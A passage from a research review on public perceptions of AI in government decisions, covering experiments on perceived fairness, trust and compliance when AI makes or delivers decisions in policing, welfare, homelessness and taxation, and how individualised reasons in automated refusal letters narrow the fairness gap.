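Police forces also use software that advises officers but doesn't communicate with the public. *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021) tested reactions to such software among 642 people in the UK. Half read about a sergeant deciding whether to stop and search some suspicious men. The other half read about an inspector deciding whether to send extra officers to a crime hotspot, which would leave fewer elsewhere. The officer relied either on personal knowledge and experience or on a new algorithmic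 tool. In every version the officer went ahead, and participants then learned whether the decision had worked.

Across both scenarios, having an algorithm make the decision changed perceived fairness by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. These results don't support the abstract's general claim that people see a decision as less fair when an algorithm makes it. Trust, meaning confidence that the officer had made a competent and appropriate decision, did fall overall, by a bit less than 0.4 standard deviations.

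All of that loss came from the hotspot scenario, where the algorithm lowered trust by nearly 0.8 standard deviations and perceived fairness by about 0.35. In the stop and search scenario, trust hardly changed and participants rated the algorithm as slightly fairer than the sergeant's judgement, although that difference may be due to chance.

This is surprising on the relational account, because being searched in the street is one of the most personal encounters people have with the police. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about racial bias in stop and search and may therefore be more open to an algorithm there. People may also object less because the sergeant still carries out the search, so the men deal with a person. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It took place in November 2020, a few months after an algorithm had downgraded almost 40%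 of A-level exam results in England. That may have made people more suspicious of algorithms in general, but it can't explain why they objected in one scenario and not the other.

People may mind AI less when it advises human decision-makers than when it replaces them. Participants in a workshop described in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) rated only 3 of 13 police uses of AI as above medium risk on average, but they consistently distinguished between tools that inform human judgement and tools that risk displacing it. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach experimentally varied how much of the decision was left to a human, with predictive policing as one of their cases.

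Reactions also depend on which agency uses the algorithm. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, surveyed 4,198 Americans in the winter of 2021–22. Participants read that either their local sheriff or the FBI was considering an AI tool to either predict where crime was likely or look for misconduct by officers. Some also read that the agency didn't yet have the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

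People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.24 standard deviations. The study had no version without AI, so it can't show how much the AI itself reduces trust. But the difference between two agencies with the same tool is not much smaller than the difference between Robin and Bobbybot, so a result from one agency may not apply well to another. Politics accounted for a good part of the gap between the sheriff and the FBI. Republicans trusted the sheriff considerably more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less.

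The warning about resources and expertise had no detectable effect. This is worrying because an agency that can't run a tool properly is more likely to treat people unfairly with it, and public trust evidently isn't a reliable sign of the problem.

### Welfare claimants and everyone else

Welfare agencies usually promote AI as a way to decide claims faster, while critics worry about wrongful refusals. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan studied how people weigh speed against wrongful refusals in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025). Their three studies covered 3,249 people in the US and the UK. In the first two, participants rated imaginary AI programs on a scale from 0 (a public servant should definitely decide) to 100 (the AI program should definitely decide). Each program was a given number of weeks faster than public servants but wrongly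 rejected more claims. These programs are fully AI-decided.

The UK study also included a program exactly as fast and accurate as the public servants, which comes close to the test that can separate the instrumental account from the relational one. Participants gave this program an average of 45.4, just below the midpoint of 50, so they still preferred the public servants, but only by 0.16 standard deviations. A small part of the resistance to machines therefore seems unrelated to speed or accuracy, as the relational account predicts. Even this part may be partly instrumental, because some participants may have doubted that the AI was as accurate as they were told. The question was also about who should decide, so the figure is only a rough guide to how fair a refusal would seem.

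On average, Americans accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week that the AI saved, and British participants accepted 5. But the Americans were comparing the AI with an eight-week wait and the British with a four-week one. Relative to those waits, the two groups' answers were almost the same, with both accepting about 2 percentage points more wrongful rejections for a wait that was 10% shorter. The third study, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, produced the same rate. An agency should not use this figure to set an acceptable error rate, because the people who are wrongly refused do not benefit from others getting their money sooner.

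Claimants were more reluctant than non-claimants. Across all combinations of speed and accuracy, their answers averaged 5.9 points lower in the first US study and 5.7 points lower in the UK. The difference is modest, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, but it means that surveys of the general public will tend to understate resistance among the people who receive the notices.

Non-claimants were also bad at guessing what claimants think. When asked to answer as a claimant would, they overestimated claimants' willingness to let the AI decide by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, even though the UK study paid people for accurate guesses. UK claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost perfectly. US claimants were off by 4.8 points, but that estimate is less certain because the sample included far fewer of them. Non-claimants who knew a claimant or had claimed other benefits did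 not seem to guess any better, so officials who once claimed benefits should probably not rely on that experience to judge how claimants will react to a letter.

Dong and colleagues also told some of the UK participants that claimants could ask for redress if they felt the AI had wrongly rejected them. Participants understood this, but it didn't significantly change their preferences. An appeal right may matter more to someone who has just lost her rent money than to someone rating hypothetical programs. Still, mentioning appeals in a notice may do little to make people accept decisions made by AI.

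### Trust can rise while people feel less in control

Fairness, trust and control don't always rise and fall together. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) analysed the answers of 1,198 people in the UK, who each read about tax administration, welfare approvals and risk assessments for bail. For each area, participants read one of five descriptions, chosen at random. One described how officials do the work now. Another described how AI could do it and the benefits. The other three described those benefits and one risk each: the government might become dependent on the AI, people might be unable to challenge its decisions effectively, or nobody might be able to see how it reached them.

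The description of AI with its benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but people's sense of losing control over important decisions also rose by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. When the description mentioned any one of the three risks, the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 in the human version to about 5.4, and trust fell below the level for human officials.

The rise in trust is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the AI description advertised improvements while the human description only explained current practice. News that the tax office had hired more staff and now answered letters in a week might have raised trust just as much. The increased sense of lost control is harder to attribute to this difference, because it appeared even though participants were reading good news. Neither result measures perceived fairness, since the questions were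 about government in general and not a particular decision. But a welfare office that asks only whether people trust its new system could get encouraging answers and miss that they feel less in control.

The three risk descriptions also suggest that the starting figures may not last. Most people know little about how a benefits office uses AI. If a newspaper reports that claimants can't find out why the system refused them, perceived fairness may fall to the lower figures, even though the office's letters haven't changed.

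*Algorithmic governance* (2025) compared how 842 top-level public administrators in Finland and 3,245 citizens reacted to automated decision-making in child protection. The experiment varied whether the process was transparent and whether a human had discretion over the result. Both features made the process seem more legitimate, with larger effects among the administrators than the citizens.

Civil servants seem to have cared more than citizens about disclosure of the algorithm, although *AI in the Public Eye*, an earlier conference abstract from the same project, had predicted the opposite because of the strong associations between transparency and openness. Like Dong's results, this is a reason for officials not to test a notice on themselves. An official who finds a paragraph about the algorithm reassuring is likely to overestimate how much it will reassure the public.

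The Finnish experiment compares different kinds of automated decision, so it doesn't measure how far legitimacy falls when a machine replaces a social worker. But it supports the idea that the loss depends on design. People can react quite differently to two systems that an agency would describe as "automated needs assessment".

### Homelessness

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people read the same homelessness decision, but some are told an officer made, wrote or delivered it and others are told an AI did. Research on AI in homelessness services mainly covers how to distribute scarce housing, and its evidence about people's reactions comes from interviews and workshops.

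In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who influence how Los Angeles's housing system sets its priorities, some of whom had been homeless themselves. The researchers showed them an AI system that places people in queues for different kinds of help, such as short-term rent assistance or permanent housing with support, so that as many as possible leave homelessness for good. The interviewees welcomed the idea, provided that the tool was designed carefully and worked alongside human decision-makers.

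These interviews are weak evidence about how fair people find decision notices. The interviewees design the housing system rather than wait for housing themselves, and both the Finnish and the welfare studies suggest that such people are poor judges of how others will react. They discussed who should get housing, while a notice to a homeless person often explains why she will get nothing. The interviews also had no comparison group, so they can't provide an effect size. Johnston and colleagues mention earlier projects that did involve unhoused people, including workshops about the failures of a housing algorithm already in use, but these also aimed to improve a tool's design, not to measure a fairness gap.

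The interviews are more useful for describing what AI would replace. Los Angeles has relied on a 35-question questionnaire that scores each person's vulnerability from 0 to 17. White people tended to score higher than others, and the score often misjudged how vulnerable someone was, so the city has revised the questionnaire and reduced its role. It isn't clear that people in the system understand how it matches them to housing. Staff withhold some of the information, partly to manage expectations and partly to stop people from gaming the process. The AI system could tell people which queue they are in, where they stand in it and perhaps how long they will wait.

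Using AI to communicate decisions in homelessness services could make them seem either more or less fair. A man who gets an automated message that he is 212th in the queue for supported housing may find that fairer than dealing with a kind caseworker who can't tell him anything. But assessing vulnerability requires understanding a person's life, and most people would probably prefer a human to do that. No experiment has tested this yet, so for now a council's most sensible assumption is that the loss in perceived fairness resembles the one in welfare or child protection, with a wide margin for error.

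### When people prefer the machine

Not everyone prefers humans. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative bureaucracy and attitudes toward automated decision making*, found that some people prefer a camera to a police officer. They showed 394 Americans a fictional news story about a city that wants to stop drivers from running red lights at a dangerous junction. The city could station an officer there or install a camera, and both options cost the same (*Humans or Machines*, an early conference abstract of the study). Each participant saw a photo of either two Black or two white officers.

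When the officers in the photo were white, 59% of Black participants preferred the camera, compared with 43% when the officers were Black, according to *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, Université Laval's French summary of the study. The photo made no significant difference to white participants. Black participants who saw white officers were more than twice as likely to rank the chance of being searched among their top concerns when judging whether policing was fair (36%, against 16%).

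Only 116 of the participants were Black, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But the explanation is convincing and fits the stop and search result. People compare a machine with the official they expect to meet, and for someone who expects prejudice, avoiding human contact is a benefit. Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases* reports a related survey of 1,468 American adults, in which support for traffic cameras rose when researchers presented the cameras as a way to reduce encounters with the police. Bradford and colleagues also cite a study of airport security in which technology made the checks seem fairer and more trustworthy.

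Members of minorities will not necessarily prefer a benefits chatbot. A red-light camera applies a simple rule to something it can detect, whereas a system that assesses benefits claims may have learned from past decisions, including prejudiced ones. A claimant who worries about discrimination has good reason to worry about that too.

More generally, how fair an algorithm seems depends on the kind of task. Lee (2018) found that people thought an algorithm was as fair as a human at a mechanical task such as scheduling shifts, but less fair at tasks that seem to need human judgement, such as hiring. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, found a similar pattern among 929 people in Germany. An AI supposedly allocated tasks at work, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places, and participants rated how mechanical or human each decision seemed. The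 more mechanical a participant thought a decision was, the fairer they thought the AI's process was.

However, people disagreed about which decisions are mechanical. The average rating for every scenario was near the middle of the scale, but individual ratings varied widely. An official may see the savings limit in the rent case as pure arithmetic, but the claimant, whose account holds £5,000 of her mother's money, will probably see a question about her family that a person should look into.

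In the same experiment, each participant got what they wanted in two of the four scenarios and not in the other two. Whether they got what they wanted had the strongest effect of anything the researchers varied, even on ratings of the process. The level of explanation made no difference. Esch and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour an effect over no effect. The factor for the influence of the result on process ratings has more than 150 digits, so the effect almost certainly exists, but the factor doesn't measure how large the effect is.

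In the two policing experiments, which varied both the outcome and who made the decision, the outcome mattered more to people. When Jane reported a burglary, a promise to send an officer raised the perceived fairness of the outcome by 0.69 standard deviations, about two and a half times as much as having a human operator did. The odds of being more satisfied were about four times as high when the police sent someone, and about 1.7 times as high when the operator was human. In Hobson's experiment, success made a decision seem fairer, while using an algorithm made no significant difference overall. Esch's experiment can't test whether the outcome matters more than who decides, because an AI made every decision in it.

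The fairness gap still matters, because a benefits office can't grant every claim to protect its ratings, but it can choose who or what tells people about a refusal. In Bradford's experiment, people rated Robin fairer than Bobbybot by about the same margin whether or not the police sent an officer, so there is no sign there that people stop caring who delivers the news when it is good.

### What to expect for a particular notice

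If the council in the rent case used a chatbot to tell the woman about her refusal, it could reasonably plan for perceived procedural fairness to fall by 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations. This assumes that benefits claimants would react to a chatbot roughly as Bradford's participants did, which is a big assumption because those participants were responding to a burglary report. The fall could be larger, because claimants are warier of AI than the general public and a refusal is worse news than a recorded crime.

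When software decides a welfare claim, the evidence suggests that people slightly prefer a human if the AI performs equally well, and prefer one much more strongly if they think the AI makes more mistakes. The experiments in policing, welfare and housing provide no estimate of how much perceived fairness falls when AI drafts a letter and an officer approves it. In theory, it should fall less than with a chatbot.

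All of these experiments also used imaginary decisions. A person who has lost her housing support might be too upset about the money to care who wrote the letter, or she might be far angrier about a machine than the survey participants were. The confidence ratings in the table therefore reflect how well each result predicts the loss of perceived fairness from a real notice, so a well-run study can still get a low rating if it measured something else.

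| Sector and study | AI role | Effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing: crime report by chat (Bradford and colleagues) | AI-delivered | Chatbot 0.32 standard deviations lower on process and 0.27 lower on outcome | Moderate that there is a loss; low on its size, because of the one-sided exclusions |
| Policing: stop and search (Hobson and colleagues) | AI advises an officer | No clear change in fairness or trust | Low |
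| Policing: extra patrols at a hotspot (Hobson and colleagues) | AI advises an officer | Fairness about 0.35 standard deviations lower, trust nearly 0.8 lower | Low, because the decision is about an area and not a person |
| Policing: sheriff or FBI (Schiff and colleagues) | AI predicts crime or detects misconduct | Trust 0.24 standard deviations higher for the sheriff; no human comparison | Low for the gap; moderate that the agency matters |
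| Traffic enforcement (Miller and Keiser) | AI-decided, in the form of a camera | 59% of Black participants preferred the camera to white officers, 43% to Black officers | Low on size; moderate that the preference for humans can reverse |
| Welfare: speed and accuracy (Dong and colleagues) | AI-decided | Preference for humans of 0.16 standard deviations at equal performance; claimants about 6 points in 100 more reluctant | Moderate that claimants are warier; low for fairness |
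| Tax, welfare and bail (Wuttke and colleagues) | AI carries out official tasks | With benefits described, trust up 0.5 points and sense of lost control up 0.36 | Low |
| Child protection (*Algorithmic governance*) | AI-decided, with or without human discretion | Transparency and human discretion raise legitimacy, more so among administrators | Moderate on direction; no human-only comparison |
| Work, garden plots and kindergarten places (Esch and colleagues) | AI-decided | Fairer when the result is favourable or the task seems mechanical; no human comparison | High that results matter; none for the gap |
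| Homelessness (Johnston and colleagues) | AI matches people to housing | Policymakers open to it; no measured effect on recipients | None for the gap |
| Letters in any of these sectors | AI-drafted | Not measured | None |

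## Whether people comply less with decisions from a machine

A small fall in perceived fairness would matter more to a council if it also led to unpaid debts and missed appointments. Suppose the council in the rent case had paid the woman £900 before it noticed her savings, and now writes to ask for the money back. She may accept the decision (stop contesting it), intend to repay, actually repay, or cooperate with the council later, for instance by promptly reporting changes in her savings. Researchers often merge these four outcomes, although any of them can occur without the others.

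She could repay the whole £900 while appealing against the decision. She could agree with the letter but not have the money. Or she could pay at once and decide never again to tell the council anything it hasn't asked about. An appeal is also a poor sign of disobedience, because the letter tells her that she may appeal.

Acceptance is the easiest of the four to study, and fair process seems to affect it. In an experiment by Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), people who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest the ruling than people who experienced an unfair one. The effect on trust was weaker among participants who blamed their result on outside causes.

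### From fair treatment to compliance

*Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) divides Tyler's account of how fair process leads to compliance into two steps. Fair treatment should make people more compliant during the encounter. It should also improve their general opinion of the police, which should make them more cooperative and law-abiding afterwards.

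One experiment supports only part of this. In *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance*, Nivette and van der Vegt (2025) had a representative sample of 2,003 US adults each read one of twelve versions of a traffic stop. Participants who read about better treatment saw the police as more legitimate, but they were not significantly more likely to say they would comply.

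The written answers suggest a reason. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms to police legitimacy and compliance* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that some people said they would do what the officer wanted even if they disagreed, because they feared the situation would escalate. If most drivers would obey even a rude officer out of fear, politeness can't raise compliance much.

Nivette and van der Vegt also ran placebo tests, in which they asked participants about features of the scene that the treatment should not affect. If people who read about a rude officer also imagine a rougher neighbourhood, a difference in their answers could come from the neighbourhood and not the rudeness. The tests and the written answers raised enough problems of this kind that the researchers warned against strong causal claims, even for the link between treatment and legitimacy.

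*Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) used the same scenarios and found a similar result. Better treatment was again associated with higher legitimacy, but the placebo questions showed that treatment alone did not explain the effect. Participants also said they would trust and obey the police because people in their society generally do, not necessarily because of how the officer behaved.

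Experiments that compare people with machines can also pick up participants' guesses about why a machine was used. Someone who reads that a chatbot took a burglary report may imagine that the police force is short of staff or considers burglary trivial. Part of the gap in perceived fairness between humans and AI would then reflect these guesses. Real victims might make the same guesses, so the gap could still appear in practice, but a more courteous chatbot wouldn't close it.

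Field trials study real encounters, but they don't always measure real compliance. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in Queensland that randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to normal practice or a script. A normal test took about 30 seconds. Officers with the script also explained the operation, invited questions, handed over a newsletter and thanked drivers for something they had done right, such as wearing a seatbelt.

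Drivers who got the script were more satisfied, by 0.18 standard deviations, and reported slightly more compliance, by 0.07 standard deviations. At that difference, the average driver in the script group reported more compliance than only about 53% of the other group. Both results come from a paper survey that few drivers returned, and the survey did not measure whether drivers actually complied.

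MacQueen and Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland in the winter of 2013–14, but it backfired. Traffic officers in the test areas used a checklist of messages and gave drivers a leaflet. Drivers' trust in the officers who stopped them and satisfaction with the officers' conduct fell compared with the other areas. Their general trust in the police and view of police legitimacy did not change significantly.

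Scottish officers already made a habit of explaining the stop and building rapport, so the checklist may have replaced good conversations with worse ones. In *Where did it all go wrong?* (2016), a follow-up based on officers' accounts, MacQueen and Bradford attribute the result partly to failures in how the force carried out the trial. A council that asks a language model to add courteous sentences to letters that staff already write well could likewise make the letters worse.

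Fair behaviour may not even make people see a process as fair. Terpstra, a researcher at Leiden Law School, used observers to record how Dutch police behaved in real encounters and interviewed people straight afterwards. Terpstra analysed 218 encounters and found no evidence that fairer behaviour made people see the process as fairer.

Other observers have recorded whether people do what the police ask. Reisig and colleagues summarise three such studies, with conflicting results. In one, disrespect reduced compliance but respect did not increase it. In another, disrespect reduced compliance and respect increased it. In the third, disrespect made no appreciable difference. These studies measure real behaviour, but their results may partly reflect officers being ruder to people who are already refusing to cooperate.

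Surveys that find a link between perceived fairness and compliance may also be measuring two effects of the same cause. A man who has always respected the police may see a brusque officer as businesslike, and he may also pay his fines on time. His respect would explain both, so retraining the officer would change neither. Influence could also run in the opposite direction, as Gibson argued about legitimacy and perceived fairness. In *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, Trinkner and colleagues (2019) describe a broader objection by the criminologists Nagin and Telep, who argue that earlier research had not ruled out that complying with an authority leads people to see it as fair and legitimate.

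There is some evidence for this objection. *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* traces young offenders' views of police legitimacy largely to the views they already held, and leaves it unclear whether fair policing improves them. In a later paper, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep defend fair treatment as valuable in itself but make more modest predictions about whether it leads people to obey the law. In *The limits of procedural justice*, David Thacher accepts that decades of research link perceived fairness to legitimacy, but finds little evidence that deliberate efforts to police more fairly will substantially increase cooperation. He adds that any tactic that does increase compliance also needs moral and legal scrutiny, a point that matters for software that can produce reassuring sentences in large numbers.

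Predicting unpaid debts from a fairness rating is therefore risky, and it is safer to use experiments that measure what people do when a machine gives them orders.

### Following a rule set by ChatGPT

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports the most direct of these experiments. In December 2025, 977 American adults did an online task that starts with 20 coins. One coin disappears every second, and participants can press a stop button at any time to keep ten cents for each coin left. The rule is to wait until a minus sign on the screen turns into a plus. The sign changes after 12 seconds, which participants don't know in advance, so obeying the rule costs them at least $1.20 of a possible $2.

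Participants have no ordinary reason to wait, because nobody punishes them for breaking the rule and breaking it doesn't affect anyone else. The researchers chose a pointless rule to see whether people obey a source when they gain nothing by it.

The researchers told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told 490 others that another American user of the same survey platform had chosen it. Everyone had to identify the source correctly before starting. Both descriptions were based on real choices. ChatGPT favoured having the rule 45 of the 100 times the researchers asked it, and 28% of 291 platform users had favoured it in an earlier pilot.

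In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% of participants followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the human group. Suri and colleagues had predicted that more people would obey the human. They then tested whether the two rates were equivalent, treating any gap smaller than 6.7 percentage points as negligible, and found that they were.

The experiment is good evidence against a large loss of obedience, but it can't rule out a smaller one. With groups of this size, the true rate for ChatGPT could still be about five percentage points lower than the rate for a human. If a council writes to 10,000 people about overpayments, a gap of that size would mean 500 fewer people complying, which the council might not consider negligible.

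Suri and colleagues explain the result by two motives that don't depend on who makes a rule. Some people respect rules as such, and about a third of participants chose to follow this one whatever other people thought of breaking it. Others go by what people around them do and approve of. When participants had to choose for a case in which at most a fifth of others disapproved of breaking the rule, about 44% in each group chose to follow it. When more than four fifths disapproved, this rose to 74% for ChatGPT's rule and 80% for the human's, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups also had similar expectations of others, guessing that a little over two thirds had followed the rule.

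On the relational account, people should have been less willing to obey ChatGPT because they felt less connected to it. They rated their closeness to ChatGPT at 3.9 on average, on a scale from 1 to 11, and their closeness to another platform user at 5.7. Yet this gap made no visible difference to how many people waited for the plus sign. But when participants chose what they would do at different levels of approval, each extra point of closeness went with about two percentage points more compliance, for both ChatGPT and the human. At that rate, ChatGPT's lower score would reduce compliance by three or four percentage points, which again is too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

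This may not be a good test of authority, because the human who set the rule was a stranger on a survey website, with no more right to give orders than ChatGPT. People might obey a council officer more readily than either. A related study by Suri and other colleagues weakens this objection, because it found similar compliance whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, an opponent or a stranger. The experimenter is the closest of these to an official, but still has far less power than a council, which can take money out of someone's benefits.

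### Telling a machine the truth

People may obey a machine as readily as a person and still be more willing to lie to it. *Does machine interaction encourage tax compliance?* (Murakami and Taguchi, 2022) describes experiments by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated for money about three times as much when dealing with a machine instead of a person. Those who cheated preferred the machine when given the choice. But nobody could catch them in those experiments, whereas a benefits office can check what people say by asking for bank statements.

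*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) added a check. In the experiment, 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany each drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number privately on a computer. One student in each session won €15 times the number they reported. The researchers had secretly put a 2 on 95 of the 100 cards, so they could tell who was lying. A student who drew a 2 stood to win €30 by reporting it honestly, or could claim €90 by reporting a 6.

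Either the experimenter or a simple algorithm then decided whether to check the winner's report, using the same procedure. Higher numbers were more likely to trigger a check, and bigger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. A winner who had drawn a 2 and reported a 6 had a 40% chance of ending up with only €15. Lying still paid, because that lie earned €60 on average. Half the students knew these rules. The others knew only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check their card and whether to reduce their prize.

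| Who checked | Checking rules | Students | Honest | Exaggerated, but not to a 6 | Reported a false 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Explained | 48 | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine | Explained | 41 | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Person | Not explained | 43 | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine | Not explained | 38 | 42% | 11% | 47% |

When students knew the rules, it made almost no difference whether a person or a machine checked, but nearly half of the students who faced the machine without knowing the rules told the biggest lie available. The share of students who lied at all did not differ significantly between the four groups, so combining a machine with unknown rules seems to have changed the size of the lies more than the number of liars.

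Among students who lied without knowing the rules, those facing the machine exaggerated by 3.7 on average and those facing the person by 3.1. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from only 39 people and the difference barely reaches statistical significance. Hiding the machine's rules had a much clearer effect. Students who lied to the machine exaggerated by 2.4 when they knew its rules and by 3.7 when they didn't.

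Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people worry less about being judged by a machine, and that uncertainty makes a lie easier to excuse. Without known odds, there is also little point in a cautious lie. Protte and Mir Djawadi found that between 83% and 91% of each group thought humans were more prone to error, so the students didn't see the machine as easier to fool. The researchers warn against applying the result directly to AI, because their machine was a rule-based algorithm and a person still looked at the card.

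Authorities often keep their checking rules secret in the hope that uncertainty will make people careful. Murakami and Taguchi note that the US tax authority classifies the formula it uses to select returns for audit, while Italy's began to publish part of its rule in 1998. The Paderborn result suggests that secrecy can have the opposite effect when a machine does the checking. Explaining the rules also has a drawback, because people can then work out which modest lies would benefit them, as more than a third of the students who knew the rules did.

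Murakami and Taguchi's own experiment is closer to dealing with a public authority. In January 2019, 78 Japanese students acted as taxpayers over 20 rounds, reporting an income that the auditor couldn't see. Of these, 38 had another student as their auditor and 40 had a computer. Taxpayers declared 78.1% of their income to a human auditor and 76.1% to the computer. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that the computer significantly reduced compliance, especially among men.

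The two-point gap is small and may not be due to the computer. The computer followed a fixed list of audit probabilities, but the student auditors could treat the list as advice, so the two groups of taxpayers may have faced different risks. The student auditors also earned money from the game. A taxpayer who cheated one of them may have felt that a fellow student was losing out, whereas a salaried official wouldn't lose out.

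The findings about personality are even less certain. The researchers expected the human auditor to make the most difference to prosocial students, who care more about other people's earnings. These students declared 84.5% to a human and 77.6% to the computer, while the others declared 76.7% and 75.1%. But when the two groups were analysed separately, the computer significantly reduced compliance only among the students who were not prosocial. The averages imply that only about seven of the 38 taxpayers with a human auditor were prosocial, which is too few to establish whether the auditor's effect depends on personality.

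If these experiments carry over to public services, a council has more reason to worry about a chatbot that asks people about their savings than about one that tells them what the council has decided. People answering questions can choose what to report, and they may be more willing to leave something out when a machine is asking. The council can reduce the risk by explaining how it checks answers.

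### From a laboratory rule to an official notice

None of these experiments followed people who had received an official notice. A demand for £900 can be based on wrong information about the person who receives it, unlike an instruction to wait for a plus sign. If the woman in the rent case suspects that the software wrongly counted her mother's £5,000, she has a good reason to withhold payment until someone rechecks the decision, which no participant in the coin task had. Compliance with a machine's decisions could therefore be lower in practice than in the experiments, particularly if people expect the machine to make mistakes.

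Enforcement, however, can make a claimant's opinion of the process matter less to whether she complies. A council can often recover an overpayment by deducting it from later benefit payments, whatever she thinks of the letter. Like the American drivers who feared escalation, she may comply because refusing would make things worse. Her opinion matters most when she has a real choice, such as whether to attend a voluntary appointment or report a change before anyone asks.

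The amounts of money and time also differ. A participant who obeyed ChatGPT gave up the price of a snack and decided within 20 seconds. A claimant may have to find £900 over several months, during which she gets reminders, talks to friends and perhaps sees an adviser. Whether she pays probably depends far more on her bank balance than on whether a person or a machine wrote the letter, which would make any effect of the writer harder to detect.

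A notice to leave a home is even harder to compare with a laboratory rule. Most tenants in England can lawfully stay until a court orders them out, and some have nowhere else to go. A tenant who stays after the notice expires may be following good legal advice. A housing department would be wrong to count her as disobedient or to blame the software that drafted the notice.

The Queensland results allow a rough estimate of how much compliance might fall. The script there raised satisfaction by 0.18 standard deviations and reported compliance by 0.07, about two fifths as much. If the same ratio applied to a fall in perceived fairness of 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations, compliance would fall by about 0.06 to 0.12. If 70% of people would otherwise have paid, that is a drop of two to four percentage points. This estimate assumes that satisfaction can stand in for fairness, that results from breath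 tests apply to debts, and that the ratio reflects cause and effect, so the true drop could easily be zero. But the coin experiment was too small to rule out a drop of this size.

A drop in perceived fairness does not prove that compliance has dropped. If a council finds that people see its new letters as less fair, it should compare what recipients of the old and new letters actually paid before it budgets for lost repayments. Steady repayments do not show that people find the letters fair either, because deductions from benefits arrive on time however angry the claimant is.

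## Writing reasons that people accept

A council that explains its decisions well can regain some of the perceived fairness it loses by using AI to make them. The best evidence comes from a study by Henning and Langenbach, in which 4,250 German participants judged the asylum, daycare and master's cases.

Every letter refused the application. The human letters ended with "Yours sincerely, Meyer". The automated ones stated that no human had been involved and that the letter was valid without a signature. The experiment therefore covers notices of decisions made by AI, but not letters that AI drafts and an official approves.

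In the daycare case, the five styles of explanation were:

- **No reasons.** The letter contained only the refusal.
- **An empty reason.** The letter added that the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations, which is true of any lawful decision.
- **The abstract rule.** The letter explained that places depend on the capacity of the chosen daycare centres.
- **A causal reason.** After the rule, the letter gave the cause in this case, which was that the centres the mother had chosen had no free places.
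- **A counterfactual reason.** After the rule, the letter described what would have changed the result. The mother could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

Causal and counterfactual reasons are both individualised reasons, meaning that they apply the rule to the facts of the person's own case.

### How much reasons help

Participants rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, both on a scale from 1 to 7. Henning and Langenbach averaged the two answers. Without reasons, the automated letters scored 0.58 points lower than the human ones. The table shows how much each kind of reason added to the score.

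| Reasons in the letter | Gain for human decisions | Gain for automated decisions | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty reason | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Abstract rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.22 |

The remaining gap is the original gap plus the human gain minus the automated gain. For causal reasons, that is 0.58 + 0.82 − 1.22 = 0.18. Comparing the average ratings directly gives almost the same gaps, 0.17 for causal reasons and 0.21 for counterfactual reasons. The results differ slightly because the gains in the table are adjusted for participants' age, gender, education and whether they had children.

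Individualised reasons made both kinds of decision seem fairer, but they helped the automated ones more. This may be because readers who see Meyer's signature assume that Meyer looked at the file, while readers of an automated letter need evidence that the file was considered, such as a fact from the applicant's own case. This would also explain why the empty reason didn't narrow the gap.

Even with causal reasons, the human letters averaged only about 4, the middle of the scale, so they still had room to improve. An automated refusal with causal reasons scored about 0.3 points higher than a signed one with only the abstract rule, so a good explanation raised perceived fairness more than a human signature did.

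The individualised letters were longer because they also contained the abstract rule, so the fairest way to measure what individualised reasons add is to compare these letters with those that gave the abstract rule alone. In that comparison, the causal sentence added about 0.5 points to the human letters and 0.7 to the automated ones, which is a lot for one sentence.

We can compare these results with the police chat experiment by converting them to standard deviations. The paper's standard errors imply that ratings of a single letter had a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 points. The gap without reasons is therefore about a third of a standard deviation, very close to the 0.32 between Robin and Bobbybot. Individualised reasons reduce it to about a tenth of a standard deviation.

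However, reasons seem to narrow the gap more for the fairness of the decision than for how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. Without reasons, the gap was nearly the same on both questions. Causal reasons reduced it to 0.13 for fairness and 0.24 for treatment, and counterfactual reasons reduced it to 0.13 and 0.29. This fits the relational account, because a good explanation can convince people that a machine got the answer right without making them feel that anyone recognised the applicant. But this is only weak evidence, because the two ratings were very closely correlated (0.88) and the paper doesn't test whether the remaining gaps differ from each other.

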